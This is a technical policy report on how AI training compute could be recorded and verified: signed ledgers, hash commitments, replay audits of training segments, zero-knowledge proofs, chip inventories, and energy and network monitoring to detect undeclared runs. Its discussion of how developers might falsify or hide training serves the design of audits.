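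A government agency that runs the database can legally demand entries, punish false ones and protect confidential fields under existing secrecy rules. But readers have to trust the agency not to alter the record, and foreign governments and developers probably won't. The agency could solve most of this problem by publishing signed summaries and inviting outside witnesses, including foreign ones.

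| | One operator with witnesses | Blockchain run by developers | Government database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could alter the record unnoticed? | The operator and enough witnesses together | Enough developers together | The agency alone, unless it adds witnesses |
| Can one party block an entry? | Yes | No, if the others follow the rules | Yes |
| What happens if one party goes offline? | New entries stop if it is the operator | The others continue | New entries stop if it is the agency |
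| Who has to run the system? | One organisation, with light work for witnesses | Every member | One agency |

A blockchain adds less than its reputation suggests when the participants are few and known. Digital currencies need agreement on the order of payments because two payments might spend the same money, but compute entries don't conflict in this way. Developer B's total is the same whether its entry comes before or after Developer C's, and a dated summary is enough to show when each company reported. Members of a blockchain would watch one another closely, but they could also share an interest in hiding something, such as an industry-wide breach of a limit, so outsiders would still want their own witnesses. With good witnesses, a single operator can run the ledger.

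A blockchain makes the most sense for a ledger whose members could not agree on any operator, which is easy to imagine if American and Chinese developers both took part. A blockchain can also play a smaller role. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to collect training logs into a Merkle tree and put only the root on a blockchain, while the logs stay private. The public record stays the same size however many events the tree covers. Any of the three designs could use a blockchain this way, as a lasting record for checking whether the logs have been changed.

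### Committing now and opening later

Some fields in the ledger, such as the exact FLOP total and the chip-hours, have to stay hidden from most readers. Hashing them is not enough if outsiders can guess the contents. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP there are only about 270 possible totals with two significant figures, so a competitor could hash them all and see which one matched. Valsorda rejected plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason. To prevent guessing, the developer adds a nonce, a long random number that it keeps secret:

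> commitment = hash(value, nonce)

To open the commitment, the developer gives the auditor the value and the nonce. Other readers learn nothing, because they would have to guess the nonce as well as the value. Cryptographers call this property hiding. The commitment is also binding, which means the developer can't give the auditor a different value, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash.

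Developer A could make a separate commitment for each confidential field. It might open the chip-hours to an auditor in March, the chip locations to a regulator in June and neither to anyone else. For something much larger, such as a dataset or a set of weights, it could commit to the root of a Merkle tree and open only the parts an auditor asks for.

The timing of a developer's commitments matters if the auditor will examine only a sample. *OVIG* (2026) has the model's owner publish the roots of the starting model and the dataset before training, along with the training rules and the number of steps. Checkers later choose at random which parts of the run to open, and their choice cannot affect the training they are checking. If the commitments came after the choice, a developer could prepare clean evidence for the parts it knew the auditor would check.

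Commitments can also handle deletion. Nobody can remove an entry from an append-only ledger, but a developer can destroy the nonce and every copy of the value, which leaves a hash that no longer reveals anything. This helps companies that are legally required to erase data, but it also helps those that want to hide something. Valsorda observes that an operator that has lost the original data looks exactly like one that refuses to produce it. A compute ledger would therefore need a minimum retention period for the evidence and a rule that a commitment the developer can't open counts as a failed audit.

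### Records of training in 2026

Several research groups have applied these methods to AI training. The most complete working system is the platform described in *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), which produces an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model. Users submit a dataset, a model and settings, but they cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment and signs the result, so the model's creator cannot write the record.

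The researchers tested the platform on one PC with a consumer graphics card. Training took 13 to 231 seconds, depending on the number of passes through the data, while producing the record took about 0.4 seconds every time. They report that the system reliably detects altered files. In their security analysis, they mostly reason through possible attacks, and they acknowledge some gaps. For example, a stolen signing key would undermine the signatures, and the system would not detect a harmful dataset in a valid format.

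The overhead would probably stay low for larger models. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At one gigabyte a second, hashing them would take under 14 minutes, and a Merkle tree lets many machines share the work. The neutral platform is much harder to scale. AIBoMGen handles only some simple tasks in one software framework, and a frontier developer is unlikely to let an outside body run its training under such restrictions. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs, but they describe the current version as a proof of concept. They also suggest that secure hardware could later let users run more of their own code.

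In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) leave the training where it is and ask for signed claims about its data, code, software environment, main settings, chip type, and start and end times. The signature ties the claims to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach them to another model. Before a company uses the model, an automated gate checks the claims and allows the model, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. The paper is a four-page proposal with a plan for testing and no results yet. A compute ledger could adopt most of these claims but would have to add the number of chips, because chip type and start and end times are not enough to calculate chip-hours.

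The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* records the training run in more detail. After each training step, or at chosen points, it records the batch of documents used, the test scores and a commitment to the weights, and links these records in a hash chain. An auditor recalculates the chain, checks the dataset's root, compares the first and last commitments with the expected models, and looks for inconsistencies among the scores. The experiments tested how well the system prices data, using just 12 training examples in each of three subjects, and did not include any attempt to tamper with the ledger.

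The design has two weaknesses. The dataset's root is computed from the documents' identifiers, so someone could change a document's text without changing the root unless the identifiers depend on the text. The system also duplicates the last hash when a level of the tree has an odd number of them, so a list of three documents has the same root as that list with the third document repeated at the end. Laurie and colleagues' method avoids this by not duplicating hashes.

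*SciCheck* argues that existing tamper-evident records for scientific work assume that researchers specify every task fully before carrying it out. But AI developers restart failed runs, change settings and add unplanned stages of training. A compute ledger should let them report these changes in new entries that refer to the old ones, so that the original forecast stays visible and an auditor can see how far the run departed from it.

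### False entries

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes four checks on a log: that an entry is in it, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same version, and that the entries are sound. Hashes, proofs and witnesses cover the first three but not the fourth, because "Lies can also be recorded in logs." If Developer B had entered 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the start, every proof would still be valid and every witness would still sign.

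With other logs, somebody can usually recognise a false entry. A website's owner can spot a certificate they never requested. The USB Armory is a small computer whose software releases go into a public log, and anyone can rebuild the software from its source code and compare the hashes. But frontier training is far too expensive for readers to repeat in full, and at first only the developer knows what its chips did.

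## Checking that an entry is true

An auditor who can't repeat a whole training run can still repeat small parts of it, using a method called replay. Each training step follows from the one before, so anyone with a checkpoint, the training code, the next batches of data and suitable chips can compute what the model should be a few hundred steps later. If the developer's record of the model at that later step is different, something in the record is wrong.

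### Replaying part of a run

Suppose Developer A agrees to such an audit. Before training, it commits to its code, settings and dataset. During the run, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to each one, which divides the run into segments between checkpoints. After training, it seals the record by posting a fingerprint of the whole series. The auditor waits until then to pick some segments at random. For each one, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint and the data. The auditor confirms that they match the commitments, re-runs the segment and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

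To make the choice of segments unpredictable, *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes using a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. The first number it publishes after the developer seals the record determines which segments the auditor checks.

Besides the weights, each checkpoint has to include the software's running averages of recent weight adjustments, the run's place in the data and in the schedule that controls the size of each adjustment, and the state of the random number generator. Xia and colleagues save all of these because a change to any of them can alter the rest of the run.

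The segments also have to form one continuous run. *SciCheck* acknowledges that, without a further check, someone could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. The auditor can prevent this by confirming that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the released model. This only requires comparing hashes, so the auditor can check every segment.

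### How many segments to check

Let f be the share of segments that are false, and assume that replaying a false segment always exposes it. One random draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and k draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. Therefore:

> chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 100 draws find one with a probability of 63%, and about 300 draws raise this to 95%.

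| Share of segments that are false | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the length of the run, so 300 draws provide the same assurance for a run of 10,000 segments, where they cover 3% of the work, as for one of a million, where they cover 0.03%. Shorter segments therefore reduce the work of an audit, although the developer has to save more checkpoints. The formula slightly overstates the work for small runs, because an auditor never needs to draw the same segment twice. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false, about 260 draws give a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

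*SciCheck* tested the formula with 10 draws per run. When 10% of a run was fabricated, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the runs would pass. Between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of network, and the excess was mostly due to chance in the draws. When half the run was fabricated, none passed.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a falsehood confined to very few segments. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 random draws find it about 3% of the time. This is a serious gap for a compute ledger, because one segment could conceal a long stretch of extra training. But extra training would usually move the weights further than in other segments, so the auditor should also compare how far the weights moved in every segment and always replay the segments where they moved furthest.

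### Proof-of-learning and Shavit's design

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, was designed to help a developer prove that it had trained a particular model. As Shavit explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, replays some of the stretches between checkpoints and accepts any result close enough to the recorded one. The 2021 method gave priority to the stretches where the weights changed most. Researchers later showed that proofs could be forged under the early schemes.

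Shavit adapted the idea to the chip snapshots in his enforcement proposal. Software built into each chip would pause it at random moments, copy the weights in its memory to storage and record a fingerprint of them. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, ask the owner for a transcript to explain each fingerprint, and replay parts of the transcript to check that it was genuine. One chip holds only a piece of a large model, but an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same piece.

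Inspectors could need to check only a small number of chips. Shavit calculates that if the limit were 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a company owned 100,000 H100 chips, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run at least twice the limit within a month of the run ending. This assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Inspectors would have to examine many more chips to catch smaller runs.

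Unlike an impostor claiming somebody else's model, the developer in Shavit's design knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute on a false transcript than it used on the training. Shavit had no provably secure method against such a developer and left this as an open problem, but he suggested some precautions. For example, developers could generate their starting weights from a public formula and a short seed, so that an auditor could confirm that training began from those weights. Otherwise, a developer could present the last part of a long run as the whole run.

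### Why honest results can differ

Replay is complicated because chips don't all give exactly the same answer to the same calculation. They store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

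Neural networks compute sums with a very large number of terms, and a chip splits each sum among thousands of small processing units. Different chips combine the partial results in different orders, so their answers may differ in the last digits. These differences can grow during training because each step starts from the results of the previous one.

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, whereas Nvidia's keep them by default. Even with the same seed, different makes of chip generate different random numbers. Most training software has a deterministic mode that makes one machine repeat its results exactly, but this does not guarantee the same results on another type of machine.

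If exact agreement is impossible, the auditor has to accept results within some tolerance. *SciCheck* sets the tolerance by replaying segments of an honest run and seeing how much the results vary. It measures the error as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment. For the image-recognition network, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At the upper end, a replay could miss the recorded result by 84% of that distance and still pass. One fabricated run passed because the verifier drew only one suspicious segment, and 35 of that segment's 50 steps had actually been computed. The check also wrongly rejected 3% of the honest runs of this network. Tightening the tolerance would catch more false segments but also reject more honest developers.

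### Replay systems in 2026

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance. They wrote training software that performs every operation in a fixed order and with the same rounding on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps and nearly 28 days on 48 H100 chips. Anyone can replay any step and should get the published result, down to the last bit. The run broke off several times and resumed from earlier checkpoints, so the team could test this by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals.

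The team published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. No ordinary computer could replay every step, so the team hopes that many volunteers will each check a few. At the speed the team measured on an eight-chip machine, a typical step would take a single H100 about 15 minutes. If a volunteer had to start from the previous published checkpoint, reaching the step furthest from it would take about a day.

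Such exactness slowed training to about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software on the same 48 chips. Utilisation was about 5%, compared with 27% for the ordinary version. Because of the slowdown, the team could use only a tenth of the training data used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and Open-1B did worse on most of the benchmarks.

Xia and colleagues reduce the overhead by requiring the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. They tested their system on fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They replayed 2,100 training steps on models of 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 13% to 50% longer than usual, with the largest increase for the longest texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the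 chip perform its operations in a fixed order. Hashing and recording added less than 1%.

They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step run in which they had planted three falsehoods. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the weights were falsely recorded as unchanged. Training had taken 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145 seconds before stopping there. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because checking a chosen step requires replaying the run from an earlier checkpoint. Targeted checks exposed the other two falsehoods. An audit that takes 40% as long as training would use far too much compute for a frontier model, but a run longer than this tiny one would need a much smaller share of its steps checked.

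The same researchers tried to reduce the number of draws by concentrating on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where some steps had used a learning rate four times too high. In a third case, where some steps had skipped their updates, the audit took 38% longer because those steps did not look unusual. The researchers chose the number of draws in each case knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not know. An auditor can use unusual changes to choose part of a sample, but still needs a random sample of the whole run.

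In *Training Witnesses*, the replay runs on the developer's own machines during training. A program takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. It writes the results to a signed certificate, which outsiders can check without repeating the training. The researchers tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, on two H100s, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected with near certainty any changes to the training data that were large enough to corrupt a model's behaviour.

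Replaying a fixed share of updates suits long runs. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, there is a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, which would be only 0.03% of a run of a million. However, the program runs on a machine that the developer controls. The practical version protects the program by scrambling its code, and relies on the assumption that the developer cannot alter, extract or imitate it. This may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, the system's first intended use. A government checking a company with billions of dollars at stake would want stronger protection, such as secure hardware.

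*SciCheck* used much smaller networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, but it tested cheating more thoroughly, in 1,620 training runs with another 1,080 as controls. Its detection scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 for the three types of network, where 1 would mean no missed cheats and no false alarms. It combined replay with a statistical check of whether the reported training looked normal. The statistical check could not detect fabricated runs that copied genuine readings, so detection depended mainly on replay. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also had to train a reference model. In total, verification took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computation as a single training run, which would be too expensive for a frontier model.

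### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that it followed its declared training procedure while keeping its weights, data and model design secret. It could also prove a statement about the run, such as that its training compute stayed below a legal threshold.

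Existing proof systems are far too slow for frontier training. One of the best takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model, and a published estimate put the overhead for full training at a factor of about 500,000. These systems also replace the chip's rounded arithmetic with a simplified version, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

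*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a method meant to avoid both problems. The developer would commit to its procedure, data and starting weights, then post fingerprints of intermediate results throughout the run. Devices on the network cables would record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, because a developer might otherwise invent a consistent record of calculations that never took place. When an auditor challenged a step, the developer would re-run it and feed the intermediate values into a proof program. The program would confirm that the values matched the earlier fingerprints, then check a random sample of the operations. Most of the saving would come from not having to repeat the training inside the proof program.

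Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. They measured some parts on small systems, but nobody has built the whole system. They also estimate that a proof of concept ready for deployment would take about 36 months, or until the middle of 2029, and this depends on solving 13 open problems that they list. Their design covers only the initial training of dense models in a single data centre. Many frontier models use a mixture of experts and nearly all go through reinforcement learning, and the design would need further work to cover either. A ledger planned for the next few years should not rely on these proofs.

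### The distance to a frontier run

The table compares the 2026 experiments, all of which are far smaller than frontier training runs. Meta was already using 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

| System | Largest model in the main tests | Chips | Who replays | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SciCheck* | 0.5 million parameters | 1 | Another scientist, afterwards | 1.5 to 2.3 times one training run |
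| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion | 2 | A program on the developer's machines, during training | Up to 19% more training time |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion, fine-tuning only | 1 | An auditor with matching chips | 13% to 50% more training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 48 | Anyone, on common hardware | About 5 times the training time |

Training Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, so if Meta had divided its run into 10,000 segments, each would have been about as large as the entire Open-1B run. Replaying 300 of them would take about 925,000 chip-hours, or 39 days on 1,000 H100s. If the full run cost $100 million, the figure Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for a model of this size, the audit would cost about $3 million, which a frontier developer could afford.

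Storage is a larger problem. A full checkpoint of this model would take up about 4 terabytes if the developer kept the weights and running averages at the same precision as Donaghy and colleagues, so 10,000 checkpoints would need 40 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves most of this space by having the verifier draw segments after each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the other checkpoints from that pass. However, the developer must not be able to tell when the last draw has happened, because it would then know that the rest of the run would go unchecked. *SciCheck* suggests giving every segment an independent chance of selection, which solves this.

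Reproducing the arithmetic exactly may be the hardest technical task. The method used for Open-1B slows training fivefold, which would add hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost of a large run, so developers would not accept it as it stands. It is more realistic for the auditor to use the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability added an overhead of only 1.6% to 8.2% when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But very large models also divide individual layers among several chips, and the deterministic settings in current software reduce the communication speed between those chips by 64% to 89%. An auditor with a smaller cluster would also have to add up the results in the same order as the thousands of chips in the original run. Donaghy and colleagues have shown that this is possible, but only for 48 chips.

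### What the auditor has to see

In an ordinary replay, the auditor needs the training code, the settings, the data for each chosen segment and a full checkpoint. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A checkpoint from near the end of the run is practically the finished model, so one careless or dishonest auditor could leak what the developer paid to train. Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor may inspect this material, which is reasonable when a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model, but not between rival developers or governments.

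Shavit proposes a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer would load its files there, the cluster would check them against the commitments and replay the chosen segments, and the auditor would learn only whether the checks passed. This should be possible well before zero-knowledge proofs are ready. The two sides would still have to agree on who supplied the chips, and a cluster able to replay parts of a frontier run would itself be a substantial data centre.

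After a successful replay, the auditor can count the operations in one segment, multiply by the number of segments and compare the result with the total in the ledger. This is a good check on the main run, but Xia and colleagues caution that a successful audit does not establish how much compute the provider used, because the chips may have done other work that left no trace in the checkpoints.

Replaying the updates to the model's weights would miss about a third of the compute in Developer B's project. The project's total under the European Commission's rules was 12.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A replay would cover the main run, the weight updates in reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning, which together come to 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rest was used to generate text with the teacher model and to make attempts during reinforcement learning. To verify that part, the auditor would need separate records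 of what the models generated, including the text that Developer B threw away.

Attempts in reinforcement learning are particularly hard to check because the model generates them during training, so the developer cannot commit to them beforehand. Shavit saw no obvious way around this in 2023, and none of the four 2026 systems in the table was tried on reinforcement learning. Replay also cannot help with a run that the developer never entered in the ledger. To find one, an auditor would have to look at all of the company's chips.

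## Accounting for compute that is never entered

A ledger can mislead its readers even if every entry is true. If Developer A trains three large models and enters two of them, replay and hashes will confirm both entries without revealing the third model. Capacity accounting therefore starts from the developer's chips instead of its entries. An auditor works out how many chip-hours the developer had over a period, subtracts everything it can explain, and considers whether the rest would be enough for a large training run:

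> chips owned or rented × hours = declared workloads + idle time + unexplained remainder

To show that it has left nothing out, a developer must declare all its workloads, not just training. Most of its chips are used to answer customers' requests or run experiments, so capacity accounting is more intrusive than the ledger it supports.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes undeclared work on known chips from undeclared chips. The balance helps only with the first. A secret data centre never appears in it, so the auditor also needs evidence that the list of chips is complete. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would choose whichever check was easier to evade. A precise account of the known chips is therefore of little use if the inventory is poor.

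### A worked balance

In its sample entry, Developer A reported a 90-day training run on 50,000 chips. Suppose the company has 500,000 chips in total, all similar to Nvidia's H100. Over the same 90 days, those chips would provide 1.08 billion chip-hours. The figures below are invented.

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The training run in the ledger | 108 | 10% |
| Serving customers | 540 | 50% |
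| Research and smaller training runs | 259 | 24% |
| Idle or under repair | 108 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 65 | 6% |
| **Total** | **1,080** | **100%** |

The unexplained remainder is equivalent to 30,000 chips running for the whole period. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, those chips could perform:

> 65 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than twice the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and just below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law on frontier AI. If the hidden run used 8-bit numbers, the total could be almost twice the threshold.

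A small remainder can therefore hide the training of a very large model. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, Developer A would have to reduce the remainder to about 0.6%. The auditor also has to add up the remainders across periods, because a training run can last longer than 90 days. At 6% a quarter, the unexplained compute would reach about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

The remainder is only an upper limit on hidden training. Most of it may come from poor records, and a few spare minutes on each of thousands of chips would be hard to turn into a training run. But Baker and colleagues note that a developer could combine a little undeclared work on known chips with a small undeclared cluster. They therefore suggest setting the limit for each at half the amount that would cause concern.

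### Counting the chips

The table compares the main kinds of evidence an auditor could use. Inventories, inspections and cloud records mostly establish how many chips a developer has, while the other methods help show what the chips did.

| Evidence | What it measures | Works on existing chips? | What it reveals about the developer | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and inventories | Number, type and location of chips | Yes, though older chips are harder to trace | Size of its fleet | Feasible within a year |
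| Data centre inspection | Whether the listed chips are present | Yes | Layout and equipment | Feasible now, given access |
| Cloud providers' records | Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Size and timing of its projects | Providers already hold much of the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips were busy, and roughly how hard they worked | Yes, with added equipment | Pattern of activity over time | Basic meters exist, but precise methods need research |
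| Network sampling | Data passing between chips or servers | Yes, though with a partial view | Potentially model secrets and customer data | Early designs |
| Hardware receipts | Operations performed and what they produced | Only with added secure hardware | Possibly just a yes or no | Years from wide use |

An inventory is easiest to build for new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from factory to data centre. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, but they are less optimistic about the millions of chips already in use, because nobody has tracked them centrally.

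Public estimates are much too rough to replace an inventory, so an auditor would need invoices and serial numbers. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. OpenAI rents its chips, and Epoch AI used the company's own figures for electrical capacity to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If the true number were at the top of that range, the additional 450,000 H100 equivalents could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or 14 times California's threshold. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gave a similar central figure but an even wider range.

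Inspectors can check an inventory by looking for a random sample of the listed chips. If 6% of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 50 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. To find those, inspectors would have to examine the building itself. Baker and colleagues suggest checking its design for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. Cameras and controls at the exits could then show whether chips moved between inspections.

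Finding a secret data centre is harder, because satellites can spot large construction projects but have trouble distinguishing AI data centres from other industrial buildings. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, partly because distributed training lets several small clusters work as one large one. The JRC's study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposes a map of known clusters based on public announcements, compulsory disclosures and chip vendors' reports of large sales. It cites a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, more than three times the number needed for the hidden run in the worked balance.

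Companies might object less to an inventory than to an account of what their chips do. As Baker and colleagues note, a list of data centres is much less useful to a competitor than weights or algorithms. Revealing locations carries a military risk, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Cloud providers already keep records on rented chips for billing and performance monitoring. The JRC study explains how a regulator could use these records to estimate the type and size of a customer's workload. If a customer has tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks, it is probably training a large model. The hardware formula then gives the customer's compute budget, an upper limit on the size of any training run. More detailed data, such as traffic between chips, would improve the estimate.

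Cloud records are attractive mainly because the cloud provider produces them, rather than the developer. This advantage shrinks when the two are closely connected and disappears when they are the same company, as with Google. The records would be most useful to a ledger as a quick check on the developer's own figures, since a provider that billed for 200,000 chips can easily contradict a customer that declared 150,000.

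### Explaining the hours

Idle time is fairly easy to verify, because electricity meters can show when chips had no power and so could not compute. It is much harder to decide how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, and Baker and colleagues examine several approaches.

The simplest method is to divide the declared operations by the speed the chips could reasonably have reached. At 40% utilisation, Developer A's training run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP accounts for all 108 million chip-hours attributed to it. If the auditor believes a competent developer would have reached 50%, the run accounts for only 86 million. The auditor then adds the other 22 million, 2% of the total, to the unexplained remainder.

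Auditors have good reason to assume high utilisation, because a low figure would leave room for undeclared work in the same hours. But this assumption penalises honest companies that use their chips inefficiently. Actual utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. If the auditor made the same adjustment to all of Developer A's declared work, the remainder would grow by about 181 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total. Even with Meta's well-documented figures for Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware-based and model-based estimates differed by 16%, so an unexplained share of 6% across a whole company would be a good result.

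Another approach estimates the number of operations from the energy the chips used:

> total operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

Energy is easy to measure, but how much computation a chip does per unit of energy depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and how often the chip fetches data from memory. The total also includes recomputation, and the auditor has to decide how much of that is reasonable.

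A more detailed method compares a chip's power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. The auditor could find the expected pattern by running the same work on a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to imitate the pattern while running something else, and they call for research into how well the method would resist this.

More precise measurement also costs more. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately could mean modifying the servers and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be a compromise. Baker and colleagues conclude that external monitoring is best suited to situations where a fairly small share of undeclared compute is not a major concern. This is a serious limitation for a ledger, since 6%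 was almost enough to reach California's threshold.

An auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by showing that certain chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips answering text requests need not. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code, and existing technology would need only minor changes. If Developer A served its customers from such groups, the auditor could set aside half of the company's chip-hours without knowing exactly what the chips did.

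The restriction would make it harder to serve images and video, and new training methods might need less communication. Chips that can only produce text can also still write synthetic data and generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which is a problem for a ledger that counts all training compute. The groups could rule out a hidden main training run but not these contributions to a model.

### Network samples and hardware receipts

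Sampling network traffic gives better evidence of what the chips did. A device called a network tap copies some of the data passing between servers or chips, and an auditor compares it with what the declared work should have produced. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, describes a system in which the developer keeps the evidence from these taps on site and the verifier sees only fingerprints and the results of random checks.

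In a draft design, Cankaya proposes simple devices that technicians could fit to existing data centres, and aims to deploy them in weeks or months. Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and preferably below 1%. These are goals for a system nobody has yet built in full. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the engineering, because taps between servers miss the traffic inside them, and monitoring every connection between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware. The auditor also cannot read encrypted traffic unless the developer shares the key.

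Cankaya also doubts that a total FLOP count would be enough to expose covert development by a hostile state, so wants evidence that identifies each individual workload. That is a higher standard than a ledger of training compute needs. A regulator may only want to know whether a company has crossed a threshold. A domestic regulator can also demand invoices, question staff and punish false statements, which governments checking each other have much less power to do.

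Hardware receipts would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues propose putting the chip and processor in an enclosure that wipes their secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The secure processor signs a record of how much computation went into each result and sends it with the result. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 5 units of compute to a model, the system can combine their receipts into one for 10 units, or confirm to an auditor that the total was below 12 without revealing the exact figure.

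The secure processors could also verify that chips were idle or offline, so a complete set of receipts could account for a data centre's full capacity. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge some open problems, such as how to count compute used to produce data elsewhere, but they consider these solvable.

The chips themselves are harder to trust. Baker and colleagues report that the security features in high-performance chips have a mixed record, and that many of their flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding a separate processor and enclosure to existing chips would be much cheaper and faster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that can verify a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, though one that counts operations would be more complex.

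Interest in these tools is growing. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss sensors, secure hardware and other ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says inspectors can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or could soon. This seems right for a rough count of chips and hours. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until there has been substantial further research. Their view is better supported for a balance precise enough to exclude a hidden frontier run.

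### When hours remain unexplained

An auditor who finds a large remainder should begin with ordinary explanations, such as a failed meter or badly labelled work. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation, and only later demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in the use of some chips. The parties should agree on these steps beforehand. Otherwise, a company that cheats could dismiss every discrepancy as a fault, and an honest company could be accused of cheating because of a broken sensor.

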